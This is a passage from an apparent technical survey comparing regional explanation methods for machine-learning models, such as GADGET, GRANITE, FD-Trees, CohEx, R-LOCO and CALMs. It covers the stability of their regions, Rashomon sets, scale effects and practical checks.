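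Even a heat map of two interacting features can be hard to read. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its end users, included one among the explanations it tested. Only a few participants interpreted it correctly, and one called it "less accessible to understand". Another saw that they could look up an age and a body weight to read off the chance of diabetes. The participants also wanted to choose which pairs of features to see, and *EUCA* suggests that software should point out the important ones.

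In the 25-person study from the 2026 paper on locally additive models, readers did better with regional curves than with heat maps, which fits this result. Each person used both formats, so differences in ability between two groups can't explain the advantage. But the sample was small, and the study is better evidence for drawing interactions as conditional curves than for any particular way of choosing the regions.

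Other research on reading graphs has concentrated on simpler displays. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, 42 academics and researchers, mostly specialists in cognitive psychology, interpreted graphs of how two variables with two levels each affected an outcome. Half saw bar graphs and half saw line graphs. A GADGET plot with five regions and a continuous feature is much more complex. Even for ordinary graphs, *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* finds no consensus on the best format and plenty of evidence that people misread them.

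In 2021, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* noted that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand, and called for more advanced user studies. No published study appears to have tested how accurately people read a shared set of GADGET regions, or at what depth they start making mistakes.

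## How do other regional methods differ from GADGET?

GADGET divides the data so that the local effects of the chosen features become more uniform within each region. Other methods aim for agreement between two explanations, similar feature importance, or independence between features. Some form regions by clustering instead of growing a tree.

### Regions where two explanations agree

Explanation methods often produce conflicting explanations of the same model. GRANITE computes two explanations and searches for regions where they nearly match. Herbinger and colleagues sort explanations by how much of a feature's interactions they include. The pure effects introduced earlier include none of these interactions, full effects include all of them, and partial effects, such as Shapley values, include a share of each. In the random-order procedure behind Shapley values, a feature's contribution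 equals its pure effect when it comes first and its full effect when it comes last.

Their example is the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_1$ is standard normal, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normal with mean $x_3$ and variance 1. The table shows the effect of $x_1$.

| Effect of $x_1$ | Whole dataset | Region $x_2=1$ | Region $x_2=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
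| Pure | 0 | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |
| Partial | $1.5x_1x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |
| Full | $3x_1x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $-3x_1$ |

For an observation with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$, the effect of $x_1$ is 0, 0.75 or 1.5, depending on the method. After a split on $x_2$, all three methods give 1.5.

Explanations can also disagree about a feature that has no interactions, depending on how they average over the features they leave out. *GRANITE* calls this averaging masking. Marginal masking varies the left-out features independently of the known ones, so the pure effect of $x_4$ is $2x_4$. Conditional masking accounts for the dependence between them. A high $x_4$ makes $x_3=1$ more likely, so the effect becomes $2x_4 + \mathbb{E}[x_3 \mid x_4]$, where the extra term is about 0.76 at $x_4=1$. Splitting on $x_3$ removes this disagreement because $x_3$ is constant in each region, so both curves have slope 2.

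For two explanations $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the disagreement in a region $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$D(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{p}\bigl(\phi_1(j) - \phi_2(j)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The average is over the observations in the region. If the two explanations use the same masking but include different amounts of interaction, minimising $D$ removes interactions. If they differ only in their masking, minimising $D$ reduces the dependence between features. Two explanations can agree and still be unreliable, since methods that both use marginal masking can extrapolate in the same way.

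### GADGET as a special case

GADGET fits this scheme because its risk compares each local effect with the regional average. Centred ICE curves are full effects and their average is a pure effect, so GADGET-PD minimises the disagreement between the two under marginal masking. GADGET-SD does the same for partial and pure effects. *GRANITE* classes GADGET-ALE as a comparison of full and pure effects under conditional masking, because ALE averages only over observations near the feature value being evaluated.

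Despite this correspondence, the methods count disagreement differently. GRANITE evaluates each effect once per observation, at the observation's own values. In the earlier model $f = x \cdot w$, the continuous feature $x$ and the binary feature $w$ would therefore each account for half of the total disagreement, whereas $x$ accounts for most of it in GADGET-PD and $w$ does in GADGET-ALE. GRANITE's approach would suit an audit of a binary feature such as gender, because the feature's weight doesn't depend on the grid.

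The two methods also stop differently. GADGET rejects a cut that improves too little on the cut above it. GRANITE grows the tree first, then removes cuts that don't reduce the disagreement enough to justify the extra regions. GRANITE can therefore keep a cut that becomes useful only in combination with later cuts, although it still searches for each cut greedily.

### Removing only the complex interactions

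GRANITE can compare the effects of pairs of features, which lets it leave two-way interactions in place to be shown as heat maps. The pure effect of a pair is its two-way interaction. The full effect adds every larger interaction that contains the pair, so the two effects differ only by interactions among three or more features.

Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate this on 2,000 observations of four independent, standard normal features, with the model

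$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2 & \text{if } x_3 \ge 0\\ -x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4 & \text{if } x_3 < 0 \end{cases}$$

GRANITE splits once, at $x_3=0$, which leaves the product $x_1x_2$ in one region and $x_1x_4$ in the other. Each product fits in one heat map. GADGET would count both products as risk and could keep splitting on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ without ever completely removing the products.

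The approach also reduced the number of regions for a simulated robot arm. A neural network predicted the distance between the arm's tip and a target from eight joint angles, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Removing all interactions produced eight regions and 64 curves, which *GRANITE* describes as overwhelming. Removing only interactions among three or more angles produced four regions. The interaction between the fifth and eighth angles had opposite signs in two of them, so a heat map for the whole dataset would have hidden much of it. In the other two regions, the full and pure effects of this pair still differed greatly.

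However, four regions with 28 feature pairs each make 112 possible heat maps. The reader has fewer regions to examine but has to know which pairs to look at. *GRANITE* helps by providing network diagrams in which thicker lines mark stronger interactions.

### GRANITE on the bike data

For the bike data, Herbinger and colleagues found regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, so the reductions don't come from fitting the noise in one sample. The table gives their results for gradient boosting as a percentage of the disagreement without regions, averaged over five random seeds.

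| Explanations compared | Source of disagreement | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and pure importance | Interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| M-plot and PD | Dependence | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | Dependence | 26% | 6% | 3% |

An M-plot averages predictions only over observations with a similar value of the feature. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error after shuffling one feature among the observations. The conditional version shuffles the feature only among observations whose other features are similar.

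Permutation importance ranks working day second of the ten features, while the conditional version gives it no importance. The scores differ because the model uses the feature, but the weekday and holiday features already determine its value. Within GRANITE's regions both scores are close to zero, but working day still matters because GRANITE used it to define the regions. The same can happen with any regional method, since a feature that separates the regions can have little left to explain inside them.

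GRANITE needs many more predictions than GADGET-PD. For each feature, it combines the feature's value from every observation with the remaining features of every other observation. With 1,000 observations and ten features, this takes 10 million predictions, compared with 200,000 for GADGET-PD with 20 grid values. Memory use grows with the square of the number of observations, so using all 17,379 hours of the bike data would mean storing about 3 billion predictions, or 24 gigabytes at eight bytes each. *GRANITE* uses samples of 1,000 to 2,000 observations to find the regions. In its timing tests on simple simulated models, preparing 1,000 observations with 30 features took less than ten seconds.

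Herbinger and colleagues name several limits besides memory use and smooth effects. They have no principled way to choose which groups of features to leave together. They removed interactions and dependence in separate analyses; removing both at once is possible but may take many splits. All of their applications use tabular data.

### FD-Trees and the cost of adding up curves

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, had already used agreement between explanation methods to justify regions. Their method, FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees), grows one tree for all features, as GADGET does. In their first example, the model returns $x_0$ if $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise, and the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The importance of $x_1$ is 0 from its PD curve, 1/24 from squared Shapley values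 and 1/6 from their version of permutation importance. An FD-Tree split their sample at $x_1=0.02$, and the three methods' feature rankings then agreed closely in both regions.

The main loss function in FD-Trees, the cost of exclusion, is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the sum of its regional PD curves and a constant. It measures the error a reader would make by adding up the curves. For independent features, this loss counts each interaction's variance once, however many features are involved. Comparing effects feature by feature leads to other weights:

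| Loss | Weight of a two-way interaction | Weight of a three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Full against pure effects | 2 | 3 |
| Partial against pure effects | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Only the ratio within a row affects the choice of cuts. GADGET-PD, which compares full and pure effects, is the most likely to cut where many features interact, and GADGET-SD is the least likely. If the regional curves are meant to reproduce the model's predictions, the cost of exclusion directly measures how well they do so.

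Laberge and colleagues criticise GADGET for needing separate trees for PD and Shapley values. They also consider GADGET-SD inefficient because it recomputes Shapley values after each split and fits splines to them. Their method, FD-Trees, computes one table of predictions in advance and uses it for the whole search. In their experiments, the table was computed from 600 observations. To save time, the method tries cuts only on the features that interact most. This screening requires no refitted models, but unlike PINT, it has no threshold for excluding chance interactions.

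They also prove that GADGET-PD's loss meets their definition of a measure of non-additivity, which makes GADGET-PD a kind of FD-Tree. An analyst could therefore grow one GADGET-PD tree and draw Shapley plots in its regions, without running GADGET-SD. However, FD-Trees have no version for ALE, and when features are correlated, some of their stored predictions are for unrealistic combinations of feature values.

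Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, instead put features that interact into one group and explain the group as a unit. For $3x_1x_2$, this would give one joint effect for the pair and require no regions, but the reader would no longer see a separate effect for $x_1$.

### Clusters instead of boxes

VINE groups the ICE curves of one feature by the similarity of their slopes and draws a central curve for each cluster. It then fits a one-split tree to each cluster to describe its members. VINE forms the clusters without checking whether a simple description exists, so the description can fit badly. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Herbinger and colleagues tried VINE in the *REPID* paper, two clusters matched a split on the feature with the strongest interaction, but with five, the clusters did not contain visibly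 similar curves.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CohEx*, cluster observations by the importance of all their features at once:

1. Pick some observations at random as centres and assign every other observation to the nearest one.
2. Recompute each observation's explanation, using only its own group as the reference data.
3. Add or remove centres so that the explanations within each group become more alike.
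4. Repeat until the groups stop improving, then start again from other random centres and keep the best result.

Like recomputing Shapley values in GADGET-SD, the second step is meant to keep the model's behaviour outside a group from influencing that group's explanation. Boundaries between the groups can also run diagonally. If an effect switches where $x_2 + x_3$ changes sign, two centres can separate the observations exactly, while GADGET needs many boxes. But a rule like "closer to this centre than to that one" is harder to apply than "working day and temperature below 0.47", especially with ten features.

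CohEx and GADGET also differ in what they count as variation. GADGET compares effects at the same value of a feature, so main effects cancel. CohEx compares each importance score with a single average for the group. For the model $f=x_1$, with $x_1$ uniform between −1 and 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1$ itself. Dividing the data at zero reduces CohEx's loss by 75%, although the model has no interactions. *GRANITE* lists CohEx as one of its special cases by treating the group average as a pure effect, but a pure effect changes with the feature's value and this average does not.

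*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proposes R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates). The method trains one model with all features and, for each feature, another without it. For every observation, it records how much the prediction worsens when each feature is missing, then clusters observations with similar changes. Each region receives one importance score per feature, not a curve.

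The method's motivating example is a model that uses $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. When $x_6 \le 0$, ordinary Shapley values still assign importance to $x_3$ and $x_4$, because their reference data include observations from both cases. GADGET-SD does not have this problem once it has split at $x_6=0$ and recomputed the values within each region, because the model does not depend on $x_3$ or $x_4$ where $x_6 \le 0$.

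R-LOCO has trouble separating regions where a feature has equal but opposite effects, which GADGET does easily. If the effect of $x_2$ is $+1$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative, omitting $x_2$ causes the same squared error in both groups, so R-LOCO does not distinguish them. Amoukou and Brunel point this out themselves and suggest including the sign of the change in the prediction.

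### Dependence between features and single changes

Molnar and colleagues developed transformation trees, which search for regions where one feature is nearly independent of the others. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the resulting group-wise interpretations as true to both the model and the data. For example, a PD curve for temperature within winter need not include predictions for hot January nights. Because the trees compare feature distributions, they would find the same regions for any model trained on the data. They can reduce extrapolation but do not address interactions, so the ICE curves in a region may still slope in opposite directions.

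A forward marginal effect answers a narrower question: how much does the prediction change if a feature increases by a chosen amount? For feature $j$ and a step of size $h$,

$$\text{FME}_j(x) = \hat f(x_j+h,\,x_{-j}) - \hat f(x_j,\,x_{-j})$$

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) proposes averaging these changes within subgroups where they are similar. The R package *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) finds the subgroups with an ordinary regression tree, treating the changes as the outcome. Small steps keep the predictions close to real data. The method can also change three or more features together, which is hard to show with curves.

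The subgroups don't necessarily reflect interactions. If the prediction is $x_1^2$ and the step is 1, the change is $2x_1+1$, so the tree will split on $x_1$ even without any other features. Such a split is still useful for the method's purpose, because the same step changes the prediction by different amounts at different starting points. Löwe and colleagues warn that the trees can vary a lot and that the results depend on the step size.

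The table compares the methods by what they make uniform.

| Method | What becomes uniform in a region | How regions form | One set for all features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET | Local effects at each value of a feature | Tree | Yes, for those in $S$ |
| GRANITE | Two explanations agree | Tree | Yes |
| FD-Trees | The model becomes nearly additive | Tree | Yes |
| VINE | Slopes of one feature's ICE curves | Clustering | No |
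| CohEx | Importance scores of all features | Clustering | Yes |
| R-LOCO | Loss from leaving out each feature | Clustering | Yes |
| Transformation trees | Distribution of one feature given the others | Tree | No |
| Forward marginal effects | Change in the prediction for one chosen step | Tree | No |

### Building the regions into the predictor

All of these methods explain an existing model, so their curves can only approximate it where interactions remain. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* instead uses the regional curves as the model itself, so they describe it exactly. Its conditionally additive local models (CALMs) add one curve value per feature, and the values of the other features determine which of that feature's curves applies.

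Training starts with an accurate reference model, usually XGBoost. The algorithm tries a tree only for features whose effects vary at least as much as the median. It keeps the tree only if it improves an additive approximation of the reference model by at least one percentage point of explained variance. It then discards the reference model and fits the curves to the data. A CALM therefore can't contain an interaction that the reference model missed.

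The table counts the 24 test datasets on which CALMs were less accurate than other models by more than the variation between cross-validation folds.

| Compared with | CALM worse, regression (14 datasets) | CALM worse, classification (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with one curve per feature | 0 | 0 |
| Additive model with two-way interactions | 8 | 3 |
| XGBoost | 11 | 4 |

CALMs clearly beat the model with two-way interactions on only one dataset, so simpler plots often mean some loss of accuracy. On regression datasets where XGBoost was better than a purely additive model, CALMs closed a median of 17% of the gap with one level of splits, 37% with two, and 49% with three. The number of interactions roughly doubled with each level.

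Using regions lost little accuracy in a test with a smooth interaction, where the outcome was $x_1^2 + \log|x_2|\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$. A CALM with four curves for $x_2$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.958, compared with 0.972 for a model with two-way surfaces and 0.531 for a model with one curve per feature.

In the user study mentioned earlier, participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with heat maps. The study did not systematically vary the order of the two formats, so practice may account for part of the difference.

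### What Effector offers

The 2026 version of Effector brings several regional methods together in one Python package. It supports PD, ALE, RHALE, Shapley values and a derivative-based version of PD. A single function call ranks the features, searches for regions and writes a report that opens in a web browser. Its standard search still grows a separate tree for each feature.

The package reports three scores. Importance measures how much the prediction varies along a feature's average curve, and heterogeneity measures how far individual effects lie from that curve. Both are in the units of the prediction. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the sum of the curves reproduces.

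For a neural network trained on the bike data, one global curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance. Splitting the curve for the hour by working day, temperature and year added 18.7 percentage points. Splitting the curve for temperature added another 1.1, for a total of 90.2% (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Splitting the curve for working day would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it added nothing after the split for the hour because both describe the same interaction, so Effector rejected it.

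This score is easier to interpret than GADGET's total $R^2$ because it measures the share of variation in the model's behaviour that the curves don't explain, here about a tenth.

With 10,000 observations and five features, preparing the PD curves took 0.27 seconds and searching for regions took about a millisecond. Shapley values took 10 to 100 times as long to prepare. Of the nine other libraries that Gkolemis and colleagues compared in July 2026, only PyFD, the research code for FD-Trees, could find regions for effect curves automatically.

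### Which methods have been tested against each other

GRANITE describes GADGET, VINE, CohEx and FD-Trees mathematically. Its experiments vary the model, the depth and the pair of explanations, but don't include a competing regional method. The CALM paper doesn't compare its models with GADGET either. It argues that the two are not competitors, because CALM models make predictions and GADGET explains a fitted model.

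Amoukou and Brunel compared R-LOCO with FD-Trees using XGBoost models trained on two datasets, Diabetes and California. They ranked the features of each observation with both methods, then set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's performance fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. R-LOCO did better throughout on Diabetes. On California, R-LOCO was better for the top three features and FD-Trees were slightly better for the next ones. R-LOCO also identified the least important features on California more accurately.

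The test somewhat favours R-LOCO, because R-LOCO defines importance as the loss of performance without a feature. FD-Trees are designed to make explanations agree, which the test doesn't measure. Setting a feature to zero can also create unrealistic inputs, so some of the loss may come from extrapolation.

The same work compares clustering with a tree on simulated data, using R-LOCO's scores for both. In the model that switches between $x_1+x_2$ and $x_3+x_4$, clustering identified 97% of the locally important features and the tree 90%. With curved effects, the figures were 86% and 73%, and with added interactions they were 67% and 50%. Given the true regions, R-LOCO reached 100%, 100% and 94% in the three cases, so most of the errors came from finding the regions. Clustering was more accurate, but Amoukou and Brunel still had to fit a decision tree to the clusters to describe them in words.

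## How far do the regions depend on the model, the sample and the scale?

GADGET describes one fitted model. Another model trained on the same data can predict equally well but contain different interactions, which would lead to different regions. This is called the Rashomon effect, and the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error form a Rashomon set. Herbinger and colleagues call the effect an important unsolved problem and leave its influence on GADGET to future work.

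### Equally accurate models

If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nearly equal throughout the data, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ make nearly the same predictions on the data. GADGET would split on $x_2$ for the first model and on $x_3$ for the second, so the two sets of regions would contain almost the same observations but be defined by different features. Two models that agree at every possible input must have the same interactions. Any difference in their interactions therefore comes from small disagreements within the tolerance, or from disagreements at inputs that the data don't cover.

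Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measured how much interactions can vary, using recidivism data on 7,214 defendants in Florida. Their score is the increase in a model's error from randomising two features together, minus the increases from randomising each one alone. For age and prior crimes, it ranged from −0.0012 to 0.0020 among neural networks with similar error. They found this range by rescaling the inputs of a trained network as far as the error tolerance allowed. Networks trained from different random starting weights covered a range less than a hundredth as wide, so an analyst who only changes the random seed may see very little of the possible variation.

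Average curves also differ between models with similar errors. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to 22 models on each of 35 regression datasets and kept those with an error at most 5% above the best model's. They averaged the PD curves of these models and computed a 95% confidence interval for the average. On 15 of the 29 datasets with results, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the interval.

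That figure overstates the disagreement, because an interval for an average is narrower than the spread of the individual curves. The interval also shrinks as the number of models grows. With only two models, resampling them gives an interval that runs from one curve to the other, so it is almost guaranteed to cover the best model. This probably explains part of why the reported coverage tends to fall when more models are nearly as good as the best.

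Their forest fire example is more convincing. The best model's PD curve for temperature fell slightly, while the average curve of the near-equal models rose. However, 21 of the 22 models were within the tolerance, which may mean that none of them predicted the fires well. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) argue that limited data can leave many good models with very different explanations.

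No published study appears to have measured how GADGET's regions change across a Rashomon set.

### Errors in the curves

Even with the cuts fixed, a regional curve is an estimate. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare PD and ALE curves with the curves that the true relationship would give. They divide the error into four parts:

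- **Model bias:** the learning method gets the relationship systematically wrong.
- **Model variance:** the model changes when it is trained on another sample.
- **Estimation bias:** the curve is systematically off for the given model, for instance because an ALE interval is too wide or empty.
- **Estimation variance:** the curve changes with the observations over which it averages.

For a PD curve computed on $n$ observations that the model was not trained on, the estimation variance at a value $x_j$ is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by $n$. If the curves are centred, only interactions contribute to it. In GADGET's terms, the variance of the curves in a region is roughly the loss divided by $n$, so

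$$\text{estimation variance} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}_j(\mathcal{A},x_j)}{n^2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of observations in the region. A cut can therefore make a curve more precise even though it leaves fewer observations. In the switch example, the slopes of $x_1$ are 3 and −3, so the centred curves have a variance of 9 at $x_1=1$. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of their average is about 0.09. A cut on the irrelevant $x_2$ halves the sample and raises the standard error to 0.13, whereas a cut at $x_3=0$ lowers it to zero. In general, a cut into two equal halves improves precision if it removes more than half of the variance.

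ALE depends more on the size of the region because it averages separately within each interval. With $K$ equally filled intervals, the relevant factor is $K/n$ instead of $1/n$.

Heiß and colleagues simulated the effect of small samples using boosted trees and 100 grid points. For a feature with interactions, they compared curves from 1,250 training observations with curves from 250 held-out observations. With overfitted models, the variance of the PD curve rose from 0.09 to 0.11, while the variance of the ALE curve rose from 1.0 to 4.7. Their study didn't include regions, but an ALE curve for a region with 250 observations would have the same problem if it used as many intervals.

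More observations don't help much when the model is unstable. For the PD curves on training data, estimation variance made up only about 3% of the total variance, and the rest came from retraining the model. Retraining may change the curves more in a small region, because they average over fewer of the model's local errors there.

Another simulation tests whether to compute curves on training or held-out data. The formula was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the mean squared error of the curve for $x_1$ from tuned boosted trees, with 1,250 observations in total.

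| Data used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Held-out fifth of the data | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |

Estimating the curves on the training data worked best because it could use all the observations, and Heiß and colleagues found little bias from reusing them. Cross-validation, which averages curves from five models, helped most when models overfitted. The PD error was almost entirely bias, probably because of extrapolation. With eight times as much data, the PD error on held-out data fell only to 0.18, while the ALE error fell to 0.005.

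These results apply to curves whose regions are already fixed. GADGET chooses its cuts to reduce the risk in the available data, so the measured reduction tends to be too high. Training data may be fine for drawing the curves, but estimating $R^2$ without this bias requires other data. In cross-validation, five models can produce five different trees, so the analyst has to choose one set of regions before averaging the curves.

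### How stable are the cuts?

A smooth interaction gives the search little reason to prefer one threshold over another. Suppose $x_1$ is the only feature of interest and $x_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1. For the product $x_1x_2$, a cut of $x_2$ at $t$ removes a share of $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-t^2)$ of the risk of $x_1$. If the slope of $x_1$ instead switches sign at $x_2=0$, the threshold matters much more:

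| Cut on $x_2$ | Risk removed, smooth product | Risk removed, abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 75% | 100% |
| At 0.2 | 72% | 67% |

A small change in the sample can easily outweigh a difference of three percentage points, but not one of 33. A threshold that stays the same across samples therefore suggests an abrupt change, although unevenly distributed data can also have this effect.

The closest evidence on real data comes from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, which uses GADGET's heterogeneity measure but builds a separate tree for each feature. The paper repeats the whole procedure, including training the reference model, on five overlapping subsets of each of 24 datasets. All five runs agreed on whether to split the feature's curve for 77% of the 376 features, and on which features the tree used throughout for 71%.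 When a rule recurred in at least three runs, its threshold typically varied by only 0.08 standard deviations.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because "not split" counts as an answer and the method never tries to split the curves of about half the features, those with below-median heterogeneity. Any two of the subsets also share three quarters of their observations. But results on bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement, were only one to three percentage points lower.

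Ordinary decision trees can be much less stable. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) reports how often trees split on the same feature in several medical datasets. For splenic injuries, every tree used the same feature for the first split. For breast cancer, the most common first feature appeared in only 39% of trees. For heart valve replacements, the most common first feature appeared in 63%, and the most common features for the two splits below the first appeared in 44% and 20%.

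Those trees predict noisy outcomes, whereas noise affects GADGET's trees only through the model. GADGET's cuts should therefore vary less as long as the model stays the same. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses a similar advantage by growing a tree on artificial inputs labelled by the model. It shows that the best split becomes stable as the number of inputs increases. A GADGET user can likewise add observations without known outcomes, preferably real ones, since artificial ones may require the model to extrapolate.

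### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the prediction. In the model $f=\exp(x_1+x_2)$, the features interact because the mixed derivative, $\exp(x_1+x_2)$, is always positive. The logarithm of the prediction is $x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction.

| | Change in $f$ as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 | Change in $\log f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | 1.72 | 1 |
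| $x_2=1$ | 4.67 | 1 |

On the original scale, GADGET would divide the data by $x_2$ because the curves of $x_1$ get steeper as $x_2$ rises. On the log scale, the risk is zero, so GADGET would not split the data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this a removable interaction and demonstrates it with 1,000 simulated observations. The interaction was significant in a regression on the outcome but not in one on its logarithm.

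The bike rental data may contain such an interaction. If warm weather raised demand by 20% at every hour, it would add 80 rentals to an hour with 400 and 4 to an hour with 20. Temperature would then seem to matter mainly during the day, even though its percentage effect was the same at every hour.

Classifiers raise the same issue because an analyst can read their output as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. Logistic regression without interaction terms adds up the features' effects on the log-odds scale. The table shows how the probability changes when one feature adds 1 to the log-odds.

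| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.029 |

A feature that changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount changes the probability most for people whose probability is near 50%. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) makes this point about medical treatments and adds that an effect that is constant in probability varies in log-odds.

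When GADGET is applied to probabilities, its regions can therefore just separate cases with predictions near 0 or 1 from cases in between, as may have happened in the COMPAS analysis. A model that adds up all effects in log-odds could produce the same pattern of larger and smaller differences by ethnicity and gender. The larger differences in predicted risk would still be real and could matter to defendants, but they wouldn't be evidence that the model uses ethnicity differently in those groups.

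Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the predictions. If raising $x_1$ increases the prediction in one region and decreases it in another, it does so on every such scale, so the curves can't be parallel. The hour of the day has this kind of interaction with working day, because rentals rise towards midday on days off and fall after the morning peak on working days. The COMPAS curves for age fall in both groups but at different rates, so a different scale might remove that interaction.

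Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds and better suited to questions about the size of a change in risk. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) considers a feature that multiplies the odds by five. To see what this means for them, users must convert their own probability to odds, multiply, and convert back. A risk of 10% becomes about 36%, while a risk of 50% becomes 83%. Log-odds are better suited to questions about how a model combines its features, but they are infinite when a forest predicts exactly 0 or 1, as sometimes happens, so the analyst has to cap such predictions first.

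### More than one way to define the interaction

Even with the model and scale fixed, the division into main effects and interactions depends on a side condition. Suppose a model predicts 4 if two binary features both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The whole prediction could count as an interaction, or part of it could count as a main effect of $x_1$, because the prediction is higher on average when $x_1=1$.

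Purification moves such parts into the main effects. For each value of $x_1$, it averages the interaction over the data, subtracts this average from the interaction, and adds it to the main effect of $x_1$. It then does the same for $x_2$ and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses purification to give additive models with interaction terms a unique form.

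Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) extends the condition to dependent features by weighting the averages by the features' joint distribution. Each interaction is then uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. The table shows the pure interaction in the example when each feature is 1 in half of the data. In the last column, the two features are equal in 90% of the data.

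| | Prediction | Interaction, independent features | Interaction, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only one feature 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Both features 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The interaction accounts for a third of the predictions' variance in the independent case and 9% in the correlated case, although the model is the same. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three functional ANOVA decompositions, which differ in how they use the distribution of the features.

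This ambiguity doesn't change GADGET's regions, because GADGET computes the risk from the local effects, not from the terms of a decomposition. In both cases above, the ICE curve of $x_1$ is flat for half of the observations and rises by 4 for the other half, so GADGET-PD measures the same risk. Only the share of the model attributed to interactions changes.

### True to the model or true to the data?

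The choice between PD and ALE partly depends on the purpose of the explanation. PD is true to the model, because it shows how the model's output changes with its inputs. ALE and other methods that follow the distribution of the data are closer to being true to the data.

An auditor has good reason to prefer explanations that are true to the model. If a model never uses a feature, the feature's PD curve is flat, whereas some methods that follow the data would attribute the effects of correlated features to it. An explanation true to the model can also show how the model behaves on unusual inputs, which someone debugging it may need to know.

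A scientist may prefer the second kind, because predictions for January nights at 30 degrees teach her nothing about the weather or the riders. Correlated features also often carry the same information, and which of them a model uses may depend on chance during training. But methods of the second kind require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to get when there are many. GADGET works with both kinds, so Herbinger and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

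Neither kind gives causal effects. In the PINT example, the outcome is $x_1\exp(x_2)$ plus noise (taking $\beta=1$), but the model uses $x_1x_3$ because $x_3$ is almost exactly $\exp(x_2)$. At $x_1=1$, raising $x_3$ by 1 raises the model's prediction by 1, and observations in the data whose $x_3$ is higher by 1 have outcomes about 1 higher. But if someone could change $x_3$ without changing $x_2$, the outcome would stay the same. Likewise, moving a case into a region defined by $x_3$ need not change how the outcome responds to $x_1$. A causal reading would need further assumptions about which features influence which, and about causes missing from the data.

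### Checks a user can run

Several inexpensive checks can show which parts of a GADGET result are stable:

1. **Compare several good models.** Train different types of model, keep those with similar error on new data, and run GADGET on each. Then apply the regions from one model to the others and compute $R^2$ again. If it stays high, the models agree on the interaction even if their own trees look different. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to PD curves, where disagreement marks areas that the data don't settle. Li, Barnard and Deng, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, propose a way to select a small set of models whose explanations differ.

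2. **Resample the data.** Repeat the search on bootstrap samples with the model fixed, then again with the model retrained each time. The difference shows how much of the instability comes from the model. Record how often each feature provides the first cut, and the range of its thresholds. *Stable variable selection for right censored data* (2012) describes a procedure that uses the most frequent split feature and its median threshold. In an earlier simulation with survival trees, this reduced the prediction error from 26% to 6%.

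3. **Test the regions on new observations.** Assign observations that played no part in the search to the regions and recompute the risk before and after the cuts. So-called honest trees, which *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) analyses, likewise use one part of the data to grow the tree and another for the estimates in its final regions.

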